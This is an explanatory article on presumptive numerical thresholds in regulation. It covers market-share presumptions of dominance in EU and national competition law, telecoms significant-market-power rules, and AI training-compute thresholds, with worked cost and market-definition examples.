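# Presumptive thresholds for regulating firms in advance: market share, user numbers and AI training compute

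## How a numerical threshold places a firm under duties

A presumptive threshold is a number above which authorities assume some fact about a firm, such as that it dominates its market, unless the firm disproves it. Competition lawyers have long used such thresholds. European courts presume that a firm with a market share above 50 percent is dominant, according to the OECD's *Safe Harbours and Legal Presumptions in Competition Law* (2017), a background note by the organisation's secretariat. Presumptive thresholds have since been adopted in digital and AI regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs).

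Once the fact is assumed, the firm usually comes under ex-ante duties, which apply before anyone has shown harm or a breach of the law. For example, a telecoms operator may have to open its network to rivals, and an AI developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities and report the results. Under liability, by contrast, a firm pays only after somebody has suffered harm, sued, and proved that the firm is responsible.

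Whether liability after harm or regulation in advance works better depends on the risk. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four deciding factors: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the danger, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A firm that understands its product and can pay for the damage already has good reason to be careful. That reason weakens if the damage could exceed everything the firm owns, or if nobody could trace it back to the firm. Regulation in advance is weakened by the regulator's lack of knowledge about the risk, which Shavell (1984) included in a formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In the model, neither instrument alone brings risk down to the right level, and using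 both is generally better than using one.

Authorities use numerical thresholds because they cannot see how risky each firm is. They choose something they can count and use it as a proxy for risk when deciding which firms to regulate.

### From the count to the duty

Legislators choose a metric, such as market share, number of users, revenue or training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model), and set a threshold on it. A firm above the threshold falls under a presumption, which is an inference from one fact to another. The firm may then offer a rebuttal, which is evidence that the inference is wrong in its case. If it offers none, or fails to convince the authority, the next step is designation, which legally places the firm, or one of its services or models, under the duties.

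*On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) quotes the logician Richard Whately's older definition, under which whatever the law presumes holds until somebody brings a good enough reason against it. The definition doesn't require the presumed fact to be probable. A presumption of this kind determines who has to speak next, and who wins if nobody does.

Salop (2017), in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case*, an article on American antitrust law, describes a presumption as an inference that a showing of Fact A implies Fact B, or makes B likely enough that the other side has to answer. In a threshold law, A is that the firm has crossed the threshold, and B is the fact that legislators care about. A firm can undermine the presumption by showing that A is false, for example because the regulator counted the same users twice. Or it can accept the count and offset the presumption by showing that B is false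 anyway. An undermined presumption carries no further weight, but one that the firm has merely offset generally keeps some weight when the decision-maker considers the evidence as a whole.

The mobile operator Kyivstar rebutted a presumption in Ukraine. Its large and stable market share suggested dominance, and the competition authority also found signs of high barriers to entry. Further inquiry showed that the market was more competitive than it had first appeared, and Kyivstar rebutted the presumption with evidence that its pricing and behaviour did not harm competition. Ukraine's delegation described the case at a meeting of competition authorities in December 2024, according to the OECD's *Summary of discussion of the Roundtable on the Use of Structural Presumptions* (2026).

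Under a presumptive threshold, the firm may dispute both A and B. The authority has to prove only that the firm crossed the threshold, and the firm has to produce evidence against the rest. The weight of that burden varies. Salop writes that a presumption against a defendant typically shifts the burden of producing evidence, but may also shift the burden of persuasion. If the burden of persuasion shifts, the firm loses when its evidence leaves the matter evenly balanced.

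Under a definitional threshold, a firm can dispute only the count. The authority again has to prove that the firm crossed the threshold, and the duties then apply however harmless the firm may be. The Biden administration's executive order on AI set a threshold of this kind. It required developers to report red-teaming results (the findings of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (Bommasani 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). Lawyers would call such a rule a conclusive presumption, but according to the OECD note, a presumption that nobody may rebut is often identical to an ordinary legal rule.

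Qualitative designation does not require a firm to meet a numerical threshold. The authority investigates the individual firm and bears the burden of proving B throughout. Some laws allow this alongside a threshold, for firms that fall below it but still look dangerous.

A presumptive threshold can work almost like a definitional one in practice, because some presumptions are nearly impossible to rebut. European courts presume, for example, that a firm which has exchanged information with its competitors and stayed in the market has used that information. To rebut this presumption, the firm may have to prove that the exchange had no influence whatsoever on its conduct, according to the OECD note. Such a right of rebuttal gives a firm little protection, so what the firm must prove matters about as much as whether the statute allows rebuttal.

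### What a number buys and what it costs

One argument for numerical thresholds is that they cost less to apply. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules, whose content legislators fix in advance, with standards such as "unreasonable risk", whose content is settled later. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards cost more to apply, both for firms deciding how to act and for officials judging them afterwards. Firms are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires. These points favour numerical thresholds where one law covers thousands of firms. They are weaker for a law aimed at a dozen AI developers, because a competent agency could perhaps assess each one individually, although a clear threshold would also let firms below it know that the duties don't apply to them.

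Numerical thresholds also save time. Brazil's delegation told the OECD roundtable that its authority generally finishes with a merger below its thresholds within 30 days, while an ordinary review of a merger above them can last up to 330 days. South Korea's delegation illustrated the harm delay can do with the case of Kakao Mobility, a taxi-hailing platform that had allegedly favoured its own taxis and eliminated nearly all its competitors before the Korea Fair Trade Commission could intervene.

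A presumption also encourages firms to disclose information, most of which they hold themselves. The OECD note describes a "proof proximity principle", under which the party with better access to the evidence should provide it. Germany's delegation said at the roundtable that its own presumptions encourage disclosure in merger cases, where companies cooperate because they want approval. Companies are less forthcoming in proceedings over abuse of a dominant position, where they have no comparable reason to cooperate. A firm that hopes to avoid designation has a reason similar to the merging company's, but only if the law allows rebuttal. Under a definitional threshold, it gains nothing by disclosing more than the number being measured.

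The first problem with thresholds is that they can misclassify firms. A false positive occurs when a firm is designated but the assumed fact about it is untrue, and a false negative when the fact is true but the firm escapes designation. The European Commission probably avoided a false positive when it cleared the Arcelik/Whirlpool merger unconditionally. Shares exceeded 50 percent in some of the markets, so a rule without rebuttal would have blocked the deal, but on further scrutiny the Commission found no substantial threat to competition.

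False negatives are harder to see because authorities seldom look closely at firms below a threshold, but mergers provide some evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Rebuttable Structural Presumptions Improve Merger Review* (2024) reports a growing number of studies that find significant consumer harm from mergers just below the size at which firms must notify the authorities. These findings do not show whether the firms had arranged their deals to stay below that size.

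The OECD note cites an argument from transaction economics that if the law treats dealings between separate firms differently from dealings inside one firm, firms will integrate or split up and otherwise carry on as before. A company close to a limit on users or revenue might similarly try to move a product into a subsidiary to avoid the limit. In merger control, Italy's competition authority can limit such manoeuvres because it obtained the power to revisit deals below the turnover thresholds when there are indications of harm.

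Numerical thresholds also go out of date. The OECD secretariat warned the roundtable that outdated methods or limited data could compromise presumptions based on market structure. The risk is presumably greater where the technology changes from year to year.

According to the OECD note, the main reason to presume B from A is a high probability that B follows from A in almost all cases. Confidence in this may come from experience, economic theory or common sense. The note also reports an argument that simple rules suit countries whose agencies have little experience, because a standard takes more skill to apply. In a new field of regulation, a young agency most needs a simple number but has little experience to help it choose one.

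### A worked example

Suppose 100 firms develop AI models and 10 of them are dangerous, meaning their models could do serious harm that safety duties might prevent. Legislators set a threshold that catches 20 firms, 8 of them dangerous and 12 harmless. They then add a right of rebuttal. Nine of the harmless firms use it successfully, but the authority also mistakenly exempts one of the dangerous firms.

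| | Threshold alone | Threshold with rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous firms under duties | 8 | 7 |
| Harmless firms under duties (false positives) | 12 | 3 |
| Dangerous firms without duties (false negatives) | 2 | 3 |
| Harmless firms without duties | 78 | 87 |
| Total errors | 14 | 6 |

Rebuttal cuts the errors from 14 to 6, which looks like an easy win. But the count treats all errors as equal. Write H for the cost of placing one harmless firm under the duties, D for the cost of leaving one dangerous firm free of them, and R for what the rebuttal proceedings cost everyone involved. The threshold alone then costs 12H + 2D, and the threshold with rebuttal costs 3H + 3D + R. Rebuttal is worth having if

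9H > D + R.

Suppose the proceedings cost 2H. If D is five times H, rebuttal lowers the total from 22H to 20H. If D is twenty times H, rebuttal raises the total from 52H to 65H, even though it cuts the number of errors by more than half. The break-even point is D = 7H. Legislators can change whether rebuttal lowers the total without changing the threshold, because H depends on what they require of a designated firm. If the duty is to file a short report, H is small and a right of rebuttal may not be worth the expense.

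The standard of proof also matters. For Salop, the burden of rebuttal depends partly on how reliably the evidence separates harmful conduct from harmless, and it rises as the evidence becomes less reliable. Suppose that a stricter standard frees only 6 of the harmless firms and none of the dangerous ones. The total cost is now 6H + 2D + R, which is lower than under the looser standard whenever D exceeds 3H. If D is twenty times H and the proceedings still cost 2H, the total is 48H, which is lower than with no right of rebuttal.

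In this example the presumption is false for 12 of the 20 firms above the line, so it falls far short of holding in "almost all cases". One can still defend it as a way of deciding who must bring the evidence, because an authority that examines 20 firms does less work than one that examines 100. That defence depends on the right of rebuttal. Without it, legislators would have to argue that D is so large, or H so small, that burdening 12 harmless firms to reach 8 dangerous ones is justified. Rebuttal also does not help the authority reach the 2 dangerous firms below the line. For that it needs a lower threshold or qualitative designation.

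Competition lawyers have argued for decades over whether it does more harm to condemn a practice wrongly (a false positive) or to allow one wrongly (a false negative). The American judge Frank Easterbrook, whom the OECD note quotes, thought false positives were worse. He reasoned that monopoly profits attract rivals, who may in time undo a wrongful acquittal, whereas firms abandon a beneficial practice that a court has wrongly condemned. The note calls this the prevailing view. Gavil and Salop disagree, arguing in *Probability, Presumptions and Evidentiary Burdens in Antitrust Analysis* that mistaken assumptions about markets and institutions have produced an excessive risk of false negatives in cases about dominant firms.

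Easterbrook's argument does not carry over easily to safety, because it relies on a force that corrects the error, and new competitors do not repair the damage from a serious accident. This raises D relative to H for AI developers, which favours a strict standard of rebuttal. The size of the effect depends on how likely the accidents are and on whether the duties would prevent them, since leaving a dangerous firm without ineffective duties does no additional harm.

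### Four questions about any threshold

Nobody can fill in the table for a real law, because nobody knows in advance which firms are dangerous. Four questions help estimate the same quantities indirectly.

1. What does the number stand for? Training compute, on Bommasani's account, can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, whereas figures on how people use a model after its release may track risk well but be difficult to collect. He finds no scientific consensus on which to use.

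2. Who measures it? Often only the firm has the data, and a firm that wants to stay below the line has an interest in a low count. The answer has to include what the authority may do if the firm will not provide the figure.

3. How can a firm rebut the presumption? It matters whether the firm may contest only the count or also the inference, what evidence the authority accepts, how convincing that evidence must be, and whether the duties apply while the authority decides.

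4. How is the number updated? Canada's merger law has since June 2024 contained a presumption of harm above certain levels of market concentration, and the government can adjust those levels by regulation, without a new act of parliament. A number that only a legislature can change is likely to lag behind the market or the technology. One that officials can change quickly gives firms less certainty about where they will stand in a few years' time.

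## Market share and the presumption of dominance in competition law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits dominant firms from abusing their position. A firm may lawfully become dominant by outperforming its rivals, but it then has a special responsibility not to distort competition. Practices that smaller firms can often use freely, such as rewarding customers who buy only from them, may be illegal for a dominant firm.

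An authority must therefore establish dominance before it can condemn the conduct. The European Court of Justice, in *Hoffmann-La Roche v Commission* (1979), defined dominance as economic strength that enables a firm to prevent effective competition and to behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, customers and ultimately consumers. Authorities cannot observe that independence directly, so they start from market share, the firm's portion of all sales in a market. A high enough share creates a presumption of dominance, but the authority must still prove the abuse. Telecoms regulators have also imposed advance duties on dominant operators without alleging any abuse.

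### From "very large" shares to 50 percent

Hoffmann-La Roche, a Swiss drug company, sold vitamins in bulk. In its *Commission Decision of 9 June 1976*, the European Commission fined the company 300,000 units of account (the Community's bookkeeping currency at the time) for contracts that required customers to buy all or most of their vitamins from Roche, or gave them fidelity rebates for doing so.

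Roche challenged the decision in court. The judges held that, outside exceptional circumstances, very large market shares are in themselves evidence of dominance. They reasoned that a firm which holds such a share for some time becomes a trading partner that customers cannot avoid, because its smaller rivals cannot quickly supply everyone who would like to leave. They did not define "very large". They also relied on other evidence. Korah, a competition law scholar, mentions Roche's technical lead and the overcapacity that would deter new entrants.

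The European Court of Justice supplied the figure twelve years later in *AKZO Chemie BV v Commission of the European Communities* (1991). AKZO, a Dutch company, made organic peroxides, which are used to produce plastics. One of them also bleaches flour. ECS, a small British supplier of flour additives, began selling that peroxide to plastics makers in 1979. At meetings late that year, AKZO threatened to sell flour additives below cost unless ECS withdrew from the plastics business.

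AKZO's internal documents showed a stable share of about 50 percent of the peroxides market from 1979 to 1982, and the company offered no evidence that the share had fallen later. The Court repeated the formula from *Hoffmann-La Roche* and added that a share of 50 percent was large enough, but gave no economic argument for the figure. It also cited other facts in support of its conclusion, including AKZO's superior knowledge of safety and toxicology and its marketing organisation, which was the most highly developed in the industry.

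The Commission had also pointed out that AKZO sold as much as all the remaining producers combined. This matters because a firm can hold 50 percent in very different markets. If two firms split a market equally, the presumption applies to both, although each may be the other's strongest constraint.

The European Commission's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024), a note for an OECD meeting, explains that a firm can rebut the presumption by showing that new competitors could enter easily, that its customers are powerful enough to resist it, or that rivals are growing rapidly. The Commission expects this evidence to be "particularly convincing", but the Commission itself seldom relies on market share alone. Apple had 100 percent of the market for distributing music streaming apps to iOS users, as the Commission defined that market, but officials still examined barriers to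 entry, network effects, app developers' bargaining power and competition for the users themselves.

### Why duration counts as well as size

The International Competition Network's *Dominance/Substantial Market Power Analysis Pursuant to Unilateral Conduct Laws*, a set of recommended practices for competition agencies, describes market power as the ability to profitably charge more than a competitive price. Dominance requires a high degree of that power, sustained for a significant period. A share from a single year is weak evidence of lasting power. If a firm has kept 55 percent of a market for ten years, its rivals have failed to win away its customers in all that time. But customers evidently change supplier quickly in a market where a firm's share went from 20 to 55 percent in two years, and they may do so again.

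EU law does not fix how long a high market share must last to indicate dominance. In its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), the European Commission says that the length of a "sustained period" depends on the product and the market. It warns that high shares may be short-lived in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, citing the 2013 *Cisco* judgment, in which rivals had challenged the approval of Microsoft's purchase of Skype. But it adds that shares which stay high and stable can be a reliable sign of dominance even in such markets.

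Korah objects that Roche might have kept its high shares because it competed effectively. A firm that must cut prices and improve its products every year to hold 55 percent has little independence, even though its share is stable. A high share that lasts is less likely to be an accident, but an authority needs evidence on prices, profits or entry to tell whether the firm is powerful or merely good at its business.

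### What the Commission's guidelines say about shares

In August 2024, the Commission published draft guidelines on exclusionary abuses, meaning conduct that shuts out competitors. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, it kept the presumption of dominance at a 50 percent market share and proposed a soft safe harbour for firms below 10 percent. A safe harbour is a level below which a firm can expect to avoid intervention, and a soft one allows exceptions. The Commission's 2009 guidance had set this level at 40 percent, so a firm with 15 or 20 percent would have had much less assurance under the draft that it was not dominant.

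The Commission adopted the final text on 3 September 2026 and restored the 40 percent figure.

- At 50 percent or more, held over a sustained period, the share is by itself evidence of dominance, save in exceptional circumstances.
- Between 40 and 50 percent, the Commission may find dominance but has to rely more on other factors, especially the number and strength of competitors. The Court found the banana supplier United Brands dominant in 1978 with a share of 40 to 45 percent.
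- Below 40 percent, dominance is "generally unlikely". The Commission may still find it, for example where customers depend on the firm or where competitors lack the capacity to serve them.

A firm with a 39 percent market share therefore has some reassurance, but it could still be found dominant. The guidelines do not bind national courts, and the EU courts may interpret the treaty differently.

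The 2024 draft also contained a second layer of presumptions, covering five practices that included exclusive supply agreements and predatory pricing. The Commission could have presumed that a dominant firm's use of these practices was capable of excluding competitors, and the firm would have had to prove otherwise. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports heavy criticism of this proposal and a shift in the final text, which the law firm expects to apply from 10 October 2026. Relying on two presumptions together increases the risk of error. If each inference were right in 80 percent of cases, and their errors were independent, both would be right in only 64 percent.

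### Germany's 40 percent and other national figures

Under section 18 of Germany's Act against Restraints of Competition, authorities and courts presume that a single firm is dominant if its market share is at least 40 percent. Groups have separate thresholds because a few large firms may avoid competing with one another even without an agreement. A group of up to three firms is presumed dominant if they together hold at least 50 percent of the market, and a group of up to five if they together hold at least two thirds.

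Three firms with shares of 20, 16 and 14 percent would fall under the group presumption, although none has a share near 40 percent. They can rebut it by showing either that market conditions give reason to expect substantial competition among them or that the group has no superior position compared with the remaining competitors. A single firm can rebut its own presumption with evidence that it faces effective competition.

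The German presumptions matter less in the Bundeskartellamt's own cases than the statute might suggest. In the OECD's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024), a collection of summaries from national delegations, Germany explains that the Bundeskartellamt, its competition authority, must investigate all the relevant facts on its own initiative. It cannot simply establish a share of 40 percent and wait for the firm to answer, so it uses the presumptions mainly as supporting arguments. They help more in private lawsuits, because a customer who sues a supplier for damages cannot search the supplier's files, and a presumption reduces the evidence the customer has to gather.

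South Korea also has a statutory presumption, at 50 percent. Its competition authority applied it in June 2023 when it fined Kakao Mobility, the taxi-hailing platform, 24.7 billion won. Kakao's share was at least 90 percent, so the exact threshold made no difference. Japan's authority gives priority to investigating cases in which a firm's share exceeds about 50 percent, but presumes nothing from the share. Mexico's competition statute sets no explicit threshold. According to the International Competition Network, the great majority of jurisdictions treat a high share as one of several factors that an authority must establish, and most of those have no presumption of dominance.

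American merger law uses a lower figure. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a merger between two banks that would together have held at least 30 percent of commercial banking in the Philadelphia area. The Court held that judges should block a merger that produces a firm with an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless clear evidence shows that the merger is not likely to harm competition. It declined to name the smallest share that would be undue, but found that 30 percent was enough.

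The American figure is used to assess mergers, while the German and European ones are used to assess whether a firm is dominant. In a merger case, a court decides whether combining two firms will probably reduce competition, which can happen even if the merged firm is not dominant. The Clayton Act covers mergers that "may" substantially lessen competition. Firms that lose a merger case remain separate and, unlike dominant firms, take on no special responsibility for their later conduct.

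| Law | Market share | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 50% | Presumption of dominance |
| Germany, one firm | 40% | Presumption of dominance |
| Germany, up to three firms | 50% together | Presumption that the group is dominant |
| Germany, up to five firms | Two thirds together | Presumption that the group is dominant |
| South Korea | 50% | Presumption of dominance |
| Japan | About 50% | Priority for investigation |
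| US, mergers | 30% after the merger, with a significant rise in concentration | Presumption that the merger is unlawful |

### Defining the market

All these figures are percentages of a market, so someone has to decide what the market includes. Suppose a firm sells 45 units of a product a year. If the market consists of 100 units, the firm's share is 45 percent, which is above Germany's 40 percent threshold. If the market also includes a similar product that sells 50 units, the total is 150 and the share is 30 percent, even though the firm's factories, customers and prices are the same. The firm falls below the threshold if the authority defines the market as larger than 112.5 units, because 45 divided by 0.40 is 112.5.

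Authorities draw a market's boundary by asking whether customers would switch to other products if prices rose. The usual method is the SSNIP (small but significant non-transitory increase in price) test. The authority starts with a narrow group of products and imagines that a hypothetical monopolist sells all of them. If the monopolist could profitably raise its price by 5 to 10 percent for a lasting period, the group is a market. If too many customers would switch for the increase to be profitable, the authority adds the closest substitute and repeats the test.

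In the example, the hypothetical monopolist sells all 100 units at 10 euros each, at a cost of 6 euros per unit, and makes a profit of 400 euros. It then raises the price to 11 euros and earns 5 euros on each unit it still sells.

- If it loses 15 units to other products, it sells 85 and earns 425 euros. The increase pays, the market stays at 100 units, and our firm has 45 percent.
- If it loses 25 units, it sells 75 and earns 375 euros. The increase does not pay, and the authority has to add the substitute. If the wider group passes the test, the market is 150 units and our firm has 30 percent.

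The break-even point is a loss of 20 units. An authority rarely knows customers' reactions that precisely, and often it lacks the data to do the calculation at all. It then uses the test as a way of thinking about the evidence.

The test also has a flaw, which lawyers call the cellophane fallacy. A monopolist that already charges the most profitable price cannot gain by charging more. If the authority starts from that inflated price, the test will indicate a wider market, and the monopolist will seem to have a modest share of it. The Commission therefore advises care with the test in dominance cases, where the firm may have raised its prices before the investigation began.

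Much of the argument in *AKZO* was about how to define the market. AKZO contended that different peroxides could not replace one another and so did not form a single market. The Court answered that 90 percent of their use was in the plastics industry, where they met a constant need that other products could not fully satisfy. It also noted that AKZO itself calculated its share for organic peroxides as a whole. Firms therefore argue for whichever market boundary gives them a smaller share, which is not always the widest one.

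After the authority has defined the market, it must still choose what to count. The Commission may measure shares by the value or volume of sales. Where a service is free, it may count users or transactions instead, and where research matters most, it may look at research spending or patents. Whether a firm reaches 50 percent therefore depends on several earlier judgements, so the threshold provides less certainty than a numerical test is supposed to. A firm can count its users or computing operations without first defining a market, although those counts involve definitions of their own.

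### How well share indicates power

The Commission's economic case for its presumptions is that, all else equal, a larger market share means more market power. It adds that large increases in share through mergers between competitors are strongly correlated with higher prices later. That evidence supports a general link between share and power, but it does not show that dominance begins at 50 percent.

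The standard textbook model of one large firm with many small rivals expresses the link as a formula. Let *s* be the large firm's share. Let *e* be the percentage by which customers cut their purchases in this market when the price rises by 1 percent, and *r* the percentage by which the rivals expand their output in response to the same increase. The most profitable margin for the large firm, as a fraction of its price, is

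margin = *s* / (*e* + (1 − *s*) × *r*).

If *e* = 1.5 and *r* = 1, a firm with a 20 percent share has a margin of about 9 percent, and a firm with a 50 percent share has a margin of 25 percent. But if rivals can expand easily, so that *r* = 5, the margin of the firm with the 50 percent share falls to 12.5 percent. Authorities accept evidence about entry and expansion as rebuttal because market share does not measure how easily rivals can expand.

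*The market share/dominance fallacy* (Nilausen and Li, 2025) argues that the presumption has no basis in economics, particularly where authorities define markets narrowly. Nilausen and Li point out that the SSNIP test shows only that a monopolist could raise its price by up to 10 percent. A firm with half the market would have less freedom than a monopolist, so its share cannot show that it can act independently "to an appreciable extent". They add that a narrow market leaves more competitors just outside it. A large retailer can open one shop in a town much more easily than a newcomer can build a national chain, so a high share of a local market may give a shop little power.

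Both authors work for Compass Lexecon, a consultancy that advises firms in competition cases, and many of its clients would benefit from a weaker presumption. They write in their own names, and their interest does not make the argument wrong. The formula supports part of it. Suppose that in the wide market of 150 units the firm has a share of 30 percent, with *e* = 1 and *r* = 1. Its margin is 0.30 / 1.70, or about 18 percent. In the narrow market its share is 45 percent, but customers can also switch to the product that the authority has left out, so *e* is higher. If *e* = 2, the margin is 0.45 / 2.55, also about 18 percent. The firm therefore has the same market power under both definitions, although its share is half as large again under the narrower one.

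Their first argument is weaker. A monopolist that passes the test can profitably raise its price by at least 5 to 10 percent, and perhaps by much more. They acknowledge that the test does not examine larger increases, so it cannot show that 10 percent is the monopolist's limit. Their conclusion that a market share proves nothing without evidence from outside the market also goes further than the Commission does. The Commission accepts that shares are less reliable where products differ greatly, and notes that a firm may then have significant power with a small share. A presumption based on market share will miss such firms, and consultants to large companies have little reason to emphasise this problem.

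Defenders of the presumption can reply that it only shifts the burden of producing evidence. If competitors outside the market would respond to a price increase, the firm can present evidence of this, and the authority must consider it. Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, accepts rebuttable presumptions in its contribution to the 2024 meeting if experience shows that the harm is probable, but it also objects that presumptions curtail the rights of defence.

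A firm's ability to rebut the presumption of dominance depends on whether it can obtain the evidence. It can readily supply its own costs and its records of lost customers. But the plans and spare capacity of potential competitors are known mainly to those competitors, who may welcome an investigation of a larger rival. An authority can compel them to answer questions, while the firm usually cannot. The authority is therefore better placed to gather this evidence, even though the presumption puts the burden on the firm.

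## Telecoms operators: from a 25 percent threshold to a dominance test

When EU countries opened their telephone markets to competition, the former monopolies still owned the lines into people's homes. A new company could hardly sell calls unless the former monopoly carried them. Competition law worked slowly, because an authority has to prove an abuse before it can act. EU legislators therefore let national telecoms regulators impose ex-ante duties on operators with significant market power (SMP). At first, regulators identified these operators mainly by a market share of 25 percent. Since a reform in 2002, they have had to show that the operator is dominant.

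### The 25 percent rule

Under the 1998 framework, the directives defined the market areas by technical characteristics, so a regulator could assess an operator's share without first applying the SSNIP test. *The New concept of 'Significant Market Power' in Electronic communications* (De Streel, 2003) lists four main areas: fixed telephony, mobile telephony, leased lines (permanent connections rented to businesses and other operators) and interconnection (passing calls between networks).

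The 25 percent figure was a presumptive threshold, because regulators could depart from it. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on market analysis and the assessment of significant market power* (2002) list what they could take into account:

- how far the operator could influence the market
- how large its turnover was compared with the market as a whole
- whether it controlled the lines or other routes to customers
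- how readily it could obtain finance
- how much experience it had in that line of business.

A regulator could use these grounds to designate an operator with 20 percent of the market that controlled the only lines into a region's homes, or to exempt one with 30 percent that had little influence on prices.

A designated operator faced the full set of duties in the directives. As de Streel points out, the regulator could not choose the most appropriate ones, so wrongly designating an operator burdened it heavily. The threshold was also so low that three operators with a third of the market each would all have crossed it, even if they competed fiercely.

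### Why legislators switched to dominance

The 2002 directives define significant market power (SMP) in the words the European Court of Justice had used to define dominance in *Hoffmann-La Roche*. De Streel, who had worked as an expert at the Commission, gives four reasons for the change. Regulators could respond more flexibly to the economics of each market. They could rely on more than forty years of competition case law, which would preserve legal certainty. Decisions would become more uniform across Europe. And duties would disappear market by market as competition developed, until competition law could replace them.

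The argument about legal certainty is the least convincing of these. An operator could find out whether it had 25 percent of the leased lines more easily than it could predict whether a regulator would consider it dominant. Case law made the dominance test familiar, but its result was still hard to predict.

The reform also changed the reason for regulating operators. The 1998 duties fell mainly on former monopolies, which had built their networks when nobody was allowed to compete with them. After 2002, the justification was that competition law could not control market power well enough, which could apply to any operator indefinitely. De Streel therefore warned that a reform meant to reduce regulation could extend it. The Commission's first list contained 18 markets for regulators to analyse, up from four areas, partly because it defined more precisely the markets regulated since 1998,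 which legislators had told it to include.

Although SMP and dominance have the same definition, an SMP designation does not establish that the operator is dominant under Article 102. A telecoms regulator has to forecast how the market will develop, often without the record of past conduct that a competition authority can usually examine. The European Commission accepts that a decision can be lawful even if the forecast behind it turns out wrong.

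### Testing the market before the operator

A regulator now starts with the retail market, where households and businesses buy services, and then examines the wholesale market, where operators buy access from one another. Suppose a country has 1 million broadband lines. The former monopoly owns 600,000 copper lines and a cable company owns the other 400,000. The former monopoly serves 350,000 customers itself and rents its remaining 250,000 lines to rivals because of existing regulation.

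The regulator first has to define the market. If consumers do not mind whether their broadband arrives by copper or cable, both belong in the same market. Otherwise, copper is a separate market in which the former monopoly owns every line. The regulator can use the SSNIP test here, but regulation may already have set the starting price. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on market analysis and the assessment of significant market power* (2018), regulators should treat a regulated, cost-based price as the competitive one unless there are strong indications that it is not. This reduces the danger of the cellophane fallacy because such a price is less likely to be inflated.

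With copper and cable in one market, the former monopoly has 35 percent of retail customers, the cable company 40 percent and the rivals 25 percent. The rivals depend on the regulation under review, so the market looks more competitive than it might without it. The Commission therefore requires a "modified greenfield approach", in which the regulator imagines the market without duties based on SMP. If the rivals lost their lines and their customers split between the two network owners in proportion to their existing shares, the former monopoly would have about 47 percent. If all those customers stayed on copper, it would have 60 percent. A regulator that relied on the observed 35 percent might remove the duties that had kept the share low.

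The market must also meet three criteria, which the Commission applies when it draws up its list:

- There are high and lasting barriers to entry, such as the cost of building a second network or a limited supply of radio frequencies.
- The market is not moving towards effective competition behind those barriers.
- Competition law alone would deal with the problem less efficiently than advance regulation, for example because somebody has to intervene frequently or quickly.

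A market has to meet all three criteria, and none of them is the operator's market share. An operator with 90 percent of a market that newcomers can easily enter should therefore have no SMP duties. The European Commission also assumed in 2002 that a market not on the list needed no advance regulation, and a regulator that disagreed had to justify its view. The reform thus removed a presumption against operators and added one in their favour at an earlier stage.

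### What a market share proves

In the example, the former monopoly has 60 percent of the wholesale market if the regulator counts the lines each company supplies to its own retail business. The weight regulators give such a share has changed since 1998.

| Share | 1998 framework | 2002 guidelines | 2018 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Normally no designation | Dominance unlikely | Dominance unlikely |
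| 25 to 40% | Designation, unless the regulator departs from the threshold | Concerns possible but unusual | Dominance unlikely, with exceptions |
| 40 to 50% | As above | Concerns about dominance normally arise | Regulator must rely on other features of the market |
| Above 50% | As above | Evidence of dominance, save in exceptional circumstances | The same, if the operator has held the share for some time |

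In 1998 a 25 percent market share was enough for an operator to be designated, but four years later an operator with a share of up to 25 percent was considered unlikely to be dominant. The 50 percent figure comes from *AKZO*.

Under the 2002 guidelines, a regulator may presume that an operator has SMP if its share is large and has remained stable over time. Fluctuating shares may indicate a lack of market power. A gradual decline suggests growing competition but does not rule out SMP. The European Regulators Group, which brought together the national regulators and the Commission, gave one reason in a working paper (ERG 2005). A former monopoly's share naturally falls when the market first opens, and a drop from 100 to 80 percent may reveal little about its power.

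The regulator also has to decide what to count. Suppose an operator carries 42 percent of call minutes but earns 52 percent of the revenue. Its share is above 50 percent only if the regulator measures it by revenue. The operator would also be charging about 50 percent more per minute than its rivals, which may itself be a sign of market power. Operators must supply the data for these calculations, and a regulator may have to make assumptions about those that do not.

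The ERG found no clear-cut link between a particular market share and dominance. It cited a standard economic model in which a few firms compete by choosing how much to sell. In this model, a firm's profit margin, as a fraction of its price, equals its market share divided by the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. If that percentage is 2, a firm's margin is 12.5 percent with a 25 percent share, 20 percent with a 40 percent share and 25 percent with a 50 percent share. The margin rises in proportion to market share, with no jump at any of the figures in the guidelines.

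For this reason, the 2002 guidelines do not let a regulator base a finding of SMP on a large share alone. They list 12 other criteria, including control of infrastructure that rivals cannot easily duplicate, economies of scale, and customers too weak to bargain. The 2018 guidelines list 16. The ERG declined to weight the criteria because their importance depends on the market. A regulator therefore cannot decide whether an operator has SMP by adding up the criteria, nor can the operator predict the decision that way.

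### Designation, duties and review

The Commission may review a designation before it takes effect if the designation would affect trade between member states. It can veto a finding that an operator has SMP, a finding that no operator does, or a market definition that departs from its list. It can give only a non-binding opinion on the choice of duties.

If the market is effectively competitive, the regulator must withdraw any existing duties. Otherwise it designates the operator and must impose at least one duty. For wholesale markets, the 2002 directives offer five, in ascending order:

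1. Transparency: the operator publishes information such as its terms and prices.
2. Non-discrimination: it offers rivals the same conditions as its own retail business.
3. Accounting separation: it keeps separate accounts for different activities, so that the regulator can see whether it favours its own retail business.
4. Access: it lets rivals use its network.
5. Price control: the regulator limits what it may charge them.

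A regulator may go further in exceptional cases, for example by making the operator sell part of its business, but only with the Commission's agreement. It can also regulate retail prices or ban the bundling of services if wholesale duties are not enough. It must choose the least burdensome way to solve the problem it has identified. If the former monopoly in the example treats its rivals worse than its own retail arm but charges them a fair price, a duty of non-discrimination may be enough.

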